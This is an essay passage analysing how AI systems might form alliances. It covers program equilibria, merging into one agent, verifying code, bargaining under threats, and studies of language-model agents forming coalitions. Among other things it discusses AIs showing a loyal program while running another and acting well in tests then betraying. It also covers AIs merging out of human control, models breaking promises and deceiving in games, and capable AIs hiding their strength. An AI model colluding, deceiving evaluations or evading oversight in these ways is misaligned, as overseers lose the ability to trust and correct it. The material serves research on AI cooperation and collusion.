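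Without the shared random numbers, a pirate can defect 75% of the time and the other two cannot reliably punish it together, because each decides separately when to act. The defector then gets at least 10.66 pieces on average. An alliance that relies on simulation may therefore need a common source of random numbers that all its members trust.

Even with shared random numbers, the agreement protects each pirate only from a single traitor. If the first two pirates defect together, one lawyer is not enough to stop them, and each gets 14 while the third gets nothing. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) notes that an ordinary equilibrium offers no guarantee against two or more players who act together, as when one person controls several devices on a network. It describes two stronger standards. An equilibrium is "resilient" if no group up to a certain size could gain by deviating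 together, and "immune" if the other players don't suffer when a group up to a certain size behaves unexpectedly. An alliance facing a dedicated opponent needs something like immunity, because that opponent may attack even when it gains nothing.

### Merging into one agent

AIs might also avoid the need for promises by becoming one agent. Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers and staff may still pursue their own interests. AIs could avoid that too by building a third AI with a mix of their goals, as in the values handshake, and giving it everything they have.

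Dai thought that the parent AIs could check the new AI as they built it, which seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Each parent would need to check it only once, whereas it would have to watch a trading partner for as long as the trade lasted. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

Minds that could not merge in this way might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal and have a trusted third party confirm that each had done so. Dai noticed that this process could stop at two groups rather than a single agent, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Each of these large blocs would then face an outsider of roughly its own size.

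In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on such laws to protect them too. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging makes AIs much stronger, developers who keep their AIs under human control would put those AIs at a disadvantage.

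### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Both methods depend on each AI seeing the program its partner actually runs. An AI could show its partner a loyal program and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, only the equilibria of the ordinary game remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of code as one of the most artificial parts of their own work.

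Testing an AI's behaviour may not be enough either. If a partner sees only how the AI acts in tests, the AI can behave well in them and betray the partner later. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter betrayal only if the AI can't tell them apart from the real situation.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose that A secretly swaps its program for a disloyal one. B notices with probability d, and then breaks the pact too. A's chance of winning is 48% if B doesn't notice and 29% if B does, compared with 43% if A stays loyal. Betrayal therefore stops paying once d is above 25%. For B, the threshold is about 31%. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, d has to be greater than

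(temptation − reward)/(temptation − punishment).

The threshold rises with the reward for betrayal. If a successful traitor gets everything, a loyal member gets half and a failed traitor gets nothing, then d, the chance that a betrayal fails, must be above 50% for loyalty to be the better choice. False alarms would make the alliance harder to hold together, because loyal members would also face retaliation. Duclaux and colleagues found that partial knowledge helps. In their simulations, cooperation generally rose as the programs learned more about each other, except in some narrow ranges where they knew very little.

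It is hard to say whether advanced AIs would reach such thresholds. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AIs could let their partners inspect copies of them, but a partner has to know that the copy it received is true. A more capable AI will probably be better at both detecting deception and deceiving, and nobody has shown which ability will grow faster. Some participants in forum debates expect examining a neural network to be easier than hiding intentions in one. If they are right, the inspector has the advantage, at least until the AI changes or replaces itself.

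Clifton also gives reasons why the ability to verify might arrive too late. Early AIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design transparent successors or examine each other's inner workings. Even if they could build such successors, the work might take long enough to leave them open to attack. And some AIs may be so complex that others could find out how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that use a lot of resources.

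Dai's proposal avoids part of the problem, because the parents can watch the new AI from the start. One suggested procedure is to build it somewhere both parents can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut both parents down. But checking the new AI doesn't reveal what its parents have held back. A parent that secretly kept a copy of itself and some computing power could later attack the new AI, and would know exactly how it worked.

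### Agreeing on the terms

Agents that can prove they will keep an agreement must still choose which agreement to make. This is simple in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one outcome in which both cooperate, but most alliances can divide their gains in many ways. Barasz and colleagues say their programs give no guidance on choosing between several good agreements. They also leave open how three agents that can read each other's code would divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on how to split it.

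*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) observes that earlier research mostly studied which agreements could last once players had settled on them, and not how players might fail to settle on one. Suppose two AIs could split a territory equally, but each submits a program that demands 60% and fights if it gets less. Both threats are credible, so the AIs fight a war that neither wanted. Clifton argues that better verification cannot fully solve this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

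Agents could reduce the risk by agreeing on a fallback. Clifton suggests layered commitments, so that if the first demands are incompatible, the programs move to a second procedure for settling the dispute, and then a third. The agents would still have to choose compatible fallbacks.

A merger has the same difficulty, since the merging AIs must agree on how to weight their goals before they build the successor. Some participants in the forum debates think bargaining is the main obstacle to cooperation among people, and see no reason AIs would find it easier. Others think enforcement is the bigger obstacle. They point to large companies, which waste effort on internal politics and monitoring their staff because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. If the second group is right, AIs that could verify each other's code would cooperate far better than people do, even if they were no better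 at bargaining.

### When an outsider can read the code

If allies can read an agent's code, enemies may be able to read it too. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a version in which the players choose programs to play for them, and the programs reason about each other using proofs. No matter how one player chooses a program, even at random, the other can find a strategy that wins almost every time.

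An alliance may have to decide which of two members to defend. If an outsider can predict the choice from the alliance's code, it will attack the other member. Choosing at random would help, but the allies may need to share their random numbers to act together, and an outsider that obtained those numbers could again predict the choice.

Anyone who reads the code can also learn what would make the allies abandon each other. A FairBot-like member defects if it cannot prove that its ally will cooperate. An outsider might therefore get the other members to desert an ally without taking control of it, by tampering with its code until it was too complicated to verify.

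Allies could limit what they reveal to one another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that disclose private information only if the other side commits to an agreement. In Clifton's version, copies of the agents inspect one another in private and report back only what the agents need to know to reach a deal. An AI could then prove its strength without revealing a secret weapon or a weakness. This should also help keep secrets from outsiders, unless an outsider has already compromised a member.

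People who want to prevent AIs from colluding have the opposite aim. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers could discourage collusion by controlling how much AIs can learn about each other. This fits Drexler's advice to give AIs few communication channels and little shared knowledge.

### When an outsider commits first

An outsider can use the same methods to bind itself, which could make a threat or a bribe to one of the members believable. As *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit whoever makes it.

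An outsider could run a program that it cannot change and that will attack unless the alliance hands over 20% of its resources. If a war would destroy 30% of those resources, the alliance loses less by giving in. But if the alliance had already bound itself never to give in, and the outsider had known this, the threat would have been pointless. Each side has a reason to commit itself before the other does. If both commit at the same time, they end up in a war that leaves both worse off.

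An alliance may be slower to commit itself than a single outsider, because its members first have to agree on a response and verify one another. Once the outsider has committed to a threat, being able to read its program does not help the alliance. Members who might otherwise have dismissed the threat as a bluff can see that the outsider will carry it out. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats, and so increase the losses from conflict.

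## Can an outsider be bought off?

An outsider that commits to a threat often wants something in return for not carrying it out. Making a concession may leave the alliance better off than fighting. How much the alliance has to offer depends largely on the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal.

### Dividing ten

Suppose an alliance and an outsider can produce 10 together, for instance by combining one side's computers with the other's data. Apart, the alliance gets 4 and the outsider gets 2. A deal therefore adds 4, and both sides gain from any split of the 10 that gives the alliance more than 4 and the outsider more than 2.

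In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such splits, now called the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. A split of 7 and 3 gives gains of 3 and 1, with a product of 3. A split of 6 and 4 gives gains of 2 and 2, with a product of 4, the largest possible. When the two sides can transfer something they both value in the same way, like money, the solution always divides the surplus equally.

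Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach, share its customers, and make $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, they would make $680 in total. Splitting the extra $280 equally leaves them with $440 and $240, so the first vendor pays the second $160 to go. The first vendor is buying off a rival, but there is no threat involved, because the second would have gone to the beach anyway.

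The figures of 4 and 2 could also describe a war over a prize of 10. If the alliance would win 60% of the time and each side would lose 2 from the fighting itself, the alliance can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and the outsider 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. Even if the prize can't be divided, the two sides can draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting. The draw is worth 6 to the alliance and 4 to the outsider. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) takes the argument for drawing lots from the political scientist Robert Powell.

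### What a threat is worth

Now suppose the outsider acquires a weapon. It can destroy 3 of what the alliance would have without a deal, but doing so uses up 1 of its own. If bargaining fails and the outsider attacks, the alliance is left with 4 − 3 = 1 and the outsider with 2 − 1 = 1. The surplus from a deal is now 8, and dividing it equally gives each side 1 + 4 = 5. Without attacking, the outsider gets 1 more than it would if it had no weapon.

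Each side's share is half of the total, plus or minus half of the difference between their payoffs at the disagreement point. An attack that does harm h and costs the attacker c changes that difference by h − c, so the threat is worth

(h − c)/2.

Here that is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A threat is worth making whenever the attack would hurt the target more than the attacker.

Nash extended his theory in 1953 to let both sides choose their threats before they bargain. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains that only the difference between the two payoffs matters at that stage. Each side therefore chooses the threat that maximises its own payoff minus the other's, even if it would never want to carry it out. Kalai and Kalai call the result the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", because they split every two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both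 players receive the same payoff, and in the competitive part, one player's gain is the other's loss. In the example, the cooperative part gives each side 5. The competitive part originally moves 1 from the outsider to the alliance, but the weapon reduces that transfer to zero.

The alliance can answer with a threat of its own. If it can spend 0.5 to destroy 1 of the outsider's resources, its share rises from 5 to 5.25. Defence may be a better investment. If a shield costs the alliance 0.5 and reduces the harm from an attack to 1, an attack would cost the outsider as much as it cost the alliance, so the outsider's threat would earn nothing. The alliance would end up with 5.5 after paying for the shield, compared with 5 without it.

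### When the members bargain separately

So far the alliance has bargained as a single party, but its members may each want a share. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is one way to set the shares. Each party receives the average of what it would add to a group if the parties joined one at a time in random order.

Suppose A and B are allied and C is the outsider. Alone, A and B can each produce 1, and C can produce 2. A and B together produce 4, either of them with C produces 5, and all three produce 10. C adds 2 if it joins first, 5 − 1 = 4 if it joins second and 10 − 4 = 6 if it joins last. C's share is the average of these, 4, which leaves 3 each for A and B.

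To include threats, the CoCo value imagines every way of dividing the players into two camps. Each camp tries to maximise its own total minus the other's. A player's share is the average lead of the camps it belongs to, calculated first for camps of each size and then across the sizes. For C, the calculation is:

| Camps | Lead of C's camp without the weapon | Lead with the weapon |
|---|---|---|
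| C against A and B | −2 | 0 |
| C and one ally against the other | 4 | 4 |
| All three together | 10 | 10 |
| **C's share** | **4** | **4.67** |

C gets only 0.67 from the weapon, because it is useless against A or B alone. Either member alone has just 1 to lose, and an attack costs 1.

Kohlberg and Neyman prefer this calculation, which John Harsanyi developed in 1963, to applying the Shapley value directly. The direct method counts the harm a threat can do but not what the attacker would lose by carrying it out. With two sides, it would give the outsider 5.5, as if the outsider lost nothing by using the weapon.

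The number of outsiders matters too. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official who can approve or block a large number of projects, each belonging to somebody else. The official contributes nothing but can expect about a quarter of the projects' total value in bribes. If two officials can each block everything, they get 42% between them, and by the same formula ten would get 82%. But if either official's approval is enough, so that neither can block the projects alone, the two get only about 8%. An alliance might therefore have to give up most of what it has if any one of many outsiders could ruin it, but much less if it can survive the loss of whatever a single outsider controls.

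### Should the alliance pay?

The CoCo value gives weight to threats even when carrying them out would be foolish. Suppose the alliance refuses to pay and insists on the old split of 6 and 4. The outsider then gets 1 if it attacks and 4 if it gives in. An outsider that cares only about its payoff will therefore give in, and an alliance that knows this will not pay.

This is the reasoning behind subgame perfection, a standard test of whether threats are credible. A set of plans passes if each player would still want to follow its plan at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. The outsider's plan to attack fails because the outsider would no longer want to carry it out once the alliance had refused. Kohlberg and Neyman use an example to show how subgame perfection and the CoCo value disagree. In their game, ordinary self-interest gives the first player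 1 and the second 5, but the first player could instead leave both with 0. Under subgame perfection, that option makes no difference and the payoffs stay at 1 and 5, while the CoCo value gives each player 3.

The outsider's threat becomes credible if the outsider has bound itself to attack if refused, or if it expects to make many such demands and wants a reputation for carrying out its threats. People also punish unfairness at their own expense. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide some money, the other often rejects a small share, even though both then get nothing.

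An alliance that cannot tell whether the outsider is bluffing has to estimate the chance of an attack. It gets 5 if it buys the outsider off. If it insists on the old terms, it gets 6 when the outsider gives in and 1 when the outsider attacks. Insisting is better on average if the chance of an attack is below 20%.

Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not use the result of a threat as their disagreement point (the outcome if bargaining fails). Giving in can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had bargained. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if each maximizes their own payoff. If they first choose threats and then apply the Nash bargaining solution, one player gets only 2.5.

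But agents may disagree about what counts as coercion. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on what would have happened by default. The second hot-dog vendor had a good reason to go to the beach. Someone who set up a stall there only to be paid to leave would be closer to an extortionist, even though the first vendor would lose just as many customers.

### Paying one attacker may attract others

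Payment also gives other outsiders a reason to acquire weapons. If a weapon earns its owner 1, anyone who can build one for less than 1 will profit. The LessWrong writer Diffractor makes this criticism of the CoCo value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If a player finds a free way to do something its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not doing it. So everyone has an incentive to invent nastier ways to hurt everyone else, even if they never use them.

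An alliance that expects many demands might do better to refuse the first one, even if the outsider really will attack. It would lose 4 by refusing, because it would get 1 instead of 5. But it would keep 1 more for each later outsider that dropped its demand as a result, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters more than four demands.

A single member has less reason to hold out. Suppose an alliance has ten equally exposed members, and each bears its own losses. A member that refuses a demand still loses 4 in the attack, but only one in ten of the demands it deters would have been made against it, so it would have to deter more than forty to come out ahead. An alliance that shares its members' losses and forbids separate payments could therefore resist threats that each member alone would give in to. This advantage lasts only if the members that have not been attacked keep contributing.

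Deterrence also depends on what each side can see. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a player who claims resources and another who sees only noisy evidence of the claim before accepting or contesting it. Some conflict occurs even when both know exactly what the other wants, and the risk is higher when the evidence is noisier. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. An alliance that punishes outsiders on the basis of secret intelligence may therefore fail to deter them, because they cannot tell which of their actions it is punishing.

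Some researchers hope to make failed threats less harmful with a surrogate goal, which gives outsiders something unimportant to threaten. For example, an AI might respond to a threat to delete a worthless file the same way it would respond to a threat to its computers. If the file is slightly easier to threaten, an outsider that wants payment will choose the file, and carrying out the threat will destroy nothing the AI values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests four ways to make language models behave like this, the simplest of which is to instruct them to. Additional training and a fixed three-step procedure were about equally good at making the model respond the same way to both kinds of threat.

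A surrogate goal does not reduce how much an AI gives up to outsiders, because the AI must give in to threats against the surrogate goal as often as it would have given in to threats against its computers. Otherwise outsiders would go back to threatening the computers. A surrogate goal also does nothing to stop an outsider that wants to cause real harm.

### Rules that reward threats less

Diffractor looked for a bargaining rule that would remove the incentive to invent weapons. Kalai and Kalai had shown that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions, so any other rule must violate at least one of them. Diffractor rejected the condition that a player should never do worse by gaining an extra option.

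The game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, shows why that condition is doubtful. If one car was built without a steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. If the first driver then gets a steering wheel, the other can reasonably demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option leaves the first driver worse off. Similarly, an alliance might make concessions to an outsider that could not stop itself from attacking, but refuse them to one that had a choice.

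Diffractor's first proposal changes the disagreement point by requiring each side's fallback to be its best response to the other's. The two sides then divide the surplus equally. Attacking is not a best response for the outsider, who would lose 1 and gain nothing, so the disagreement point returns to 4 and 2, and the split to 6 and 4. Diffractor would also allow a correlated equilibrium, in which the players coordinate their fallbacks with a shared random signal, much as drivers use a traffic light, and neither can gain by ignoring it.

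Diffractor acknowledges two problems with the proposal. Many games have several such fallbacks, and the players would have to agree on one before they could bargain about anything else. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to three or more players, because a coalition's value depends on whether the other players unite against it, form smaller groups or act alone.

A reader raised another difficulty. The rule is meant to discourage threats, but it could reward an AI for making itself enjoy destruction. Suppose the outsider changed itself to value the attack at slightly more than the 1 it loses by attacking. Attacking would then be its best response if talks failed, and the disagreement point would be 1 for the alliance and just over 2 for the outsider. Splitting the surplus equally would give the outsider just over 5.5, more than the 5 it could get with an ordinary threat.

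The same reader doubted that such threats are irrational. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance might reasonably include an attack, because the policy as a whole brings it a better deal.

Diffractor later developed a different rule, the ROSE value, which averages the results of each side moving first. The first mover assumes that the other side will otherwise do what is best for itself, offers it just enough to cooperate instead, and keeps the rest. Suppose the outsider has a weapon that it can use without loss to itself, and equally well whatever the alliance does. The weapon would not increase the outsider's share, because firing it would reduce the total by as much as it reduced the alliance's fallback. A threat to attack only if the alliance refuses can still increase that share, but the increase depends on how much the outsider gains from the alliance's surrender, not on how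 much harm the attack would do.

This protection makes it harder to profit from threatening to withhold something, but also harder to profit from supplying it. Suppose an outsider has data that is worth 5 to the alliance and nothing to itself. The alliance pays 2.5 for the data under the CoCo value, but almost nothing under the ROSE value, because the outsider loses nothing by handing it over. An outsider that expected so little might never collect the data.

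A rule helps only if both sides use it. If the alliance ignores threats and demands 6, while the outsider counts them and demands 5, their demands add up to 11 when only 10 is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early advanced AIs might make such incompatible demands, because the abilities that make a system intelligent do not necessarily make it good at bargaining.

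### An opponent with nothing to gain from a deal

All these rules divide the surplus from a deal, but with some opponents a deal produces no surplus. Suppose an outsider gains exactly what the alliance loses. If a fight would leave the alliance with 4 out of 10, the outsider values that result at 6. The outsider would reject any deal that left the alliance with more than 4, and the alliance would reject any deal that left it with less. This is true even if fighting is wasteful, because the outsider counts whatever the alliance loses as its own gain. Each side can get only what it can force, so the alliance can improve its position only by defending itself better.

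This is the dedicated opponent in its purest form. An outsider that hates the alliance but also wants resources for itself might still accept a deal. Return to the original example, where the two sides get 4 and 2 apart and can produce 10 together. Suppose the outsider counts each unit that the alliance loses as 1, and each unit that it receives itself as w. If a deal raises the alliance's share by g, the outsider receives 4 − g more than before. It accepts only if w(4 − g) is greater than g, which means that

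g < 4w/(1 + w).

The alliance can gain at most 2 from the deal if w is 1, 0.36 if w is 0.1, and 0.04 if w is 0.01. Hatred alone does not rule out an agreement, but the alliance's possible gain shrinks to zero as w, the outsider's interest in anything else, approaches zero. Even a small gain may not be real if the outsider can spend its share on a later attack.

The alliance could instead try to buy off the agents that a dedicated opponent might recruit. Suppose the alliance has 10, and the opponent has a 10% chance of taking all of it alone or a 40% chance with a helper. If the opponent promises the helper all the loot, the helper can expect 4 minus its losses from fighting. The alliance can expect to keep 9 if the helper stays out and 6 if it joins, so it should pay the helper at most 3 to stay out. That bribe works only if the helper's losses from fighting would be more than 1. An opponent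 can therefore outbid a much richer alliance for an opportunist's help.

### When those left out can retaliate

An alliance that included everyone would have no outsiders. Treutlein examines whether a universal agreement would be stable among agents in distant parts of the universe that have no contact with one another. To be stable, the agreement has to be in the core, meaning that no subgroup would do better by leaving.

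A bargain that looks reasonable can fail this test. In one of Treutlein's examples, A, B and C get 3 each if they act alone. The Nash solution gives A and B 4.33 each, and C 5.67. But A and B can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. They can help C much more than C can help them, so they have no reason to include C on those terms. A division of 5, 5 and 3 is stable, but it gives C no more than C would get alone.

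What a subgroup could get by leaving depends on how everyone else responds. Treutlein compares three assumptions:

- Those left out do whatever would hurt the subgroup most. This allows outright threats, and it makes leaving so unattractive that it produces the largest core.
- They form any coalitions they like and cooperate efficiently within them, but do not hurt the subgroup for the sake of it. The subgroup prepares for the worst result that could follow.
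- They each do what is best for themselves, as they would if nobody cooperated.

Treutlein proves that the core always contains at least one outcome under the second assumption, and therefore also under the first. The proof requires each agent's payoff to be a sum of contributions, one from each agent, so the value of one agent's help never depends on what the others do.

Under the third assumption, the core can be empty. In Treutlein's example, A and B get 5 each and C gets 15 when everyone acts alone, because C benefits from what A and B do for themselves. If A and B pursue a shared goal, they get 8 each, but C's payoff falls to 5. A stable agreement would have to give A and B at least 8 each and C at least 15, and no combination of actions can do that. One possible agreement gives them 6, 6 and 17, which is better for all three than acting alone, but A and B would abandon it to work together.

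In demanding 15, C ignores the possibility that A and B will ally. Under the second assumption, C can count on only 5, and the outcome of 8, 8 and 5 is stable. Treutlein therefore suggests a disagreement point that gives each agent the best it could secure if the others formed coalitions for their own benefit and made no threats. C would have to accept that an alliance between A and B may harm it even though neither intends to.

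The proof does not show how the agents would choose between several stable outcomes. Its condition on payoffs also excludes most wars. An agent can send a distant ally resources whose value does not depend on what anyone else sends, but whether one more defender saves an ally under attack usually depends on how many others have come.

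## What AI agents do when they can form alliances

Most of the arguments so far about what agents would do depend on assumptions about their goals, foresight and honesty. Researchers can also put AI agents in games where alliances are possible and watch what they do. Few of these games include an outsider that attacks the group, and the most direct test of such an attack uses simple learning programs, not language models.

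### Eight agents against two thieves

Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, used the Junior High Game, in which ten players compete for popularity. Popularity represents wealth and power, and everyone starts with 100. In each round, a player can keep its tokens to protect itself, give them to other players to raise their popularity, or use them to steal popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect. All the players can become more popular by giving to each other, but some can gain popularity faster by stealing from the rest.

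Two of the ten players were thieves that followed a fixed script. In the first round they kept all their tokens, which let them recognise each other. They then both attacked the weakest player who was not a thief, and moved on to the next when that player had nothing left. No threat or payment could stop them, so they resembled a dedicated opponent in that respect, although they also profited from their attacks. Two thieves could destroy all eight of the others if those eight failed to coordinate.

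Earlier agents had coped badly with thieves. Agents tuned to play like people eliminated only about half of them. Agents that had evolved in games with thieves eliminated 99%, but did so by keeping about 90% of their tokens, and their average popularity fell from 100 to 72 over 30 rounds.

Kretchmer and Crandall tried three ways to improve on this. They gave some agents a measure of fear, which rises when another group is aggressive, large or growing fast, or when other players say they fear that group. They let some agents chat, using messages such as invitations, accusations and announcements of an attack. They also varied the training partners, so that some agents played alongside random members of the population, some alongside exact copies of themselves, and some alongside a mixture. All the agents evolved over 200 generations in games with two thieves. The table gives average results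 over 100 games for agents without the fear measure.

| Training partners | Chat | Final popularity, with thieves | Thieves eliminated | Final popularity, no thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 81 | 96% | 123 |
| Random | Yes | 85 | 99% | 119 |
| Mixture | No | 136 | 96% | 240 |
| Mixture | Yes | 153 | 98% | 226 |
| Copies | No | 149 | 93% | 283 |
| Copies | Yes | 181 | 97% | 265 |

The agents' training partners made the biggest difference. Without chat, agents that evolved among copies of themselves ended with 83% more popularity than agents that evolved among random partners. Chat added another 21% for those that evolved among copies. Fear alone made no significant difference.

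Every version eliminated more than 90% of the thieves, so the main difference was how much the agents gave up to be safe. Agents with random partners kept 81% of their tokens and gave away 18%. Agents trained among copies of themselves kept 44% and gave away 52%, because they had learned to fight the thieves together and help each other grow.

Even a successful defence did not save everyone. In a typical game among agents trained with copies, the thieves brought down two of the eight before the others eliminated the thieves.

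The agents were also vulnerable to players that became dangerous later. When five of them played with five of the human-like agents, everyone often prospered. In other games, several human-like agents became powerful and then destroyed the rest. Agents without chat frequently failed to stop them. Kretchmer and Crandall think the best defence is to prevent anyone from becoming so strong. The fear measure was meant to do this, but the agents never learned to use it that way. Their training had included only thieves that attacked from the second round on.

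### How often language models settle into groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu used a worked example to show how the effort of coordination can outweigh a new member's skills. They also ran an experiment in which they asked six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to form groups to answer questions. One agent could move in each round. An episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds.

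There were 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of choosing groups. Two were baselines that did not use a language model's judgement. A grouping counted as stable if no single agent preferred to be somewhere else. The last column of the table shows how often an agent gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

| Method | Stable groupings | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% | – |
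| Formula that picks the best immediate move | 52.1% | 71% |
| Asking the model directly | 41.8% | 64% |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 58.4% | 74% |
| Taking a majority vote of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% |
| Protocol designed for coalitions | 73.2% | 86% |

The coalition protocol has an agent list each group's skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, consider the effort of coordinating, and state a preference. Guo and colleagues attribute the protocol's success mainly to making agents' choices consistent. An agent that changes its mind each time it considers the same choice will keep switching groups, and its partners may too.

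Under this protocol, groupings were stable 81% of the time when all the agents were Claude, 79% when all were GPT-4, and 62% when all were Llama, compared with 73% for the mixed population. But the mixed population answered 81% of the questions correctly, more than any single model did. This supports the idea that similar agents ally more easily but have a narrower range of abilities.

The stability figures come from the agents' stated preferences, which may not match their interests. By the study's formula, each of the six agents would get more than 0.5 working alone and less than 0.2 in any pair. Agents that followed the formula would all have stayed alone. The stability test also covers only one agent leaving at a time, so a grouping could pass even if two members would gain by leaving together. No agent could gain by betraying its group, and nobody attacked any group.

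Promises are less reliable when players can gain by breaking them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models on a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, then secretly write their orders. Over eight games each, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. They most often broke promises of support for another player or of a joint attack, which an ally in danger relies on. Some of these failures may have come from confusion rather than deliberate betrayal. Models that became dominant also increasingly classed every other player as an enemy.

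### Loyalty to the same maker

Newer studies suggest that language models may divide by developer. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that knew each other's model family had to elect a leader. Transcripts show some GPT agents responding to a coalition of Qwen agents by calling for "a unified Gpt front". One switched its vote to another GPT agent and urged a third to do the same. This amounts to a small counter-coalition, but a few transcripts are not enough to show how common such behaviour is.

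*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) found a weaker preference for models from the same provider, which appeared even though the players had anonymous names. In each of 999 games, seven players drawn from 49 models talked in private and voted each other out until two remained. The eliminated players then voted for the winner. A finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get the vote of a player from its own provider than that of a player from another provider. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, but too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic's. Models may recognise a familiar style of argument, or find it more persuasive.

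GPT-5.5, the strongest player, still won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when an average player would win one in seven. The other six could have united to vote it out early, but the names were anonymous, so they didn't know which player it was. A coalition can only target the strongest AI if it can identify it, so a capable AI might hide its strength.

### When thinking alike makes things worse

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies agents that share a scarce resource, such as electricity or computing power. In each round, three or four agents separately decide whether to request one unit. If they request more than the system can supply, it overloads. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit when there is enough or holds back when there is not. Otherwise, it loses a point.

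If four agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to request one of two units, three or more would make a request and overload the system 5 times in 16, or 31.25% of the time. Smaller language models overloaded it 53.8% of the time, and larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so 72.5% of the time. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike about the same history tend to make the same choice, and that more capable models may do this more.

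That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The 43 runs also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Personality alone could have a large effect. In games with three large-model agents and one unit, the system overloaded 25% of the time when all three agents had instructions to be cautious, and 89% of the time when they had instructions to be optimistic.

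Mori and Johnson compare the result to *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's novel about stranded schoolboys who split into hostile tribes. Their three "tribes" are groups of agents that behaved similarly: 48.1% were opportunistic, 27.3% aggressive and 24.7% conservative. These groups were not alliances, since the agents could not communicate and did not know that the other players were language models.

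Similarity helps when everyone needs to make the same choice. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options. They came to agree without any reward for doing so, and more capable models could generally maintain a consensus in larger groups. Members of an alliance have to agree on whom to defend, but they also have to spread out, because if they all rush to the same place, they leave everything else unguarded.

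### A game that rewards betrayal

John Nash and three other game theorists designed the four-player game *So Long Sucker* in 1950. Players need allies to survive but must eventually betray one to win. In January 2026, a developer had four language models play it against each other: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

GPT-OSS won 67% of short games, in which each player began with three chips, and Gemini won 9%. For games with seven chips, which lasted about three times as long, the developer first reported win rates of 10% for GPT-OSS and 90% for Gemini. The later account, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, gives 20% and 70%. In both accounts Gemini overtakes GPT-OSS in the longer games, but the size of the change is uncertain.

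Gemini's main trick was to offer to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank", and then refuse to return them. It did not do this in 16 games against three copies of itself. The copies took turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the games. Gemini may have cooperated because it expected its opponents to reciprocate, or because all four copies settled on the same routine. Either way, an AI's cooperation with copies of itself is weak evidence of how it would treat a different ally.

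The developer then let people play against three AIs. The human players won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. People finished only about a tenth of the sessions they started, but few seem to have left because they were losing. The AIs had eliminated fewer than 1% of those who played at least one turn before leaving.

When an AI could eliminate another player's piece, it chose an AI's piece 86% of the time. Random choices would hit an AI about two-thirds of the time while all four players remained, so the AIs seem to have favoured attacking each other. The human players could let them fight and then defeat the survivors. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to unite against humanity, but these AIs did not unite against the human players. They are far weaker than superintelligences, though, and the rules gave them no reason to protect one another.

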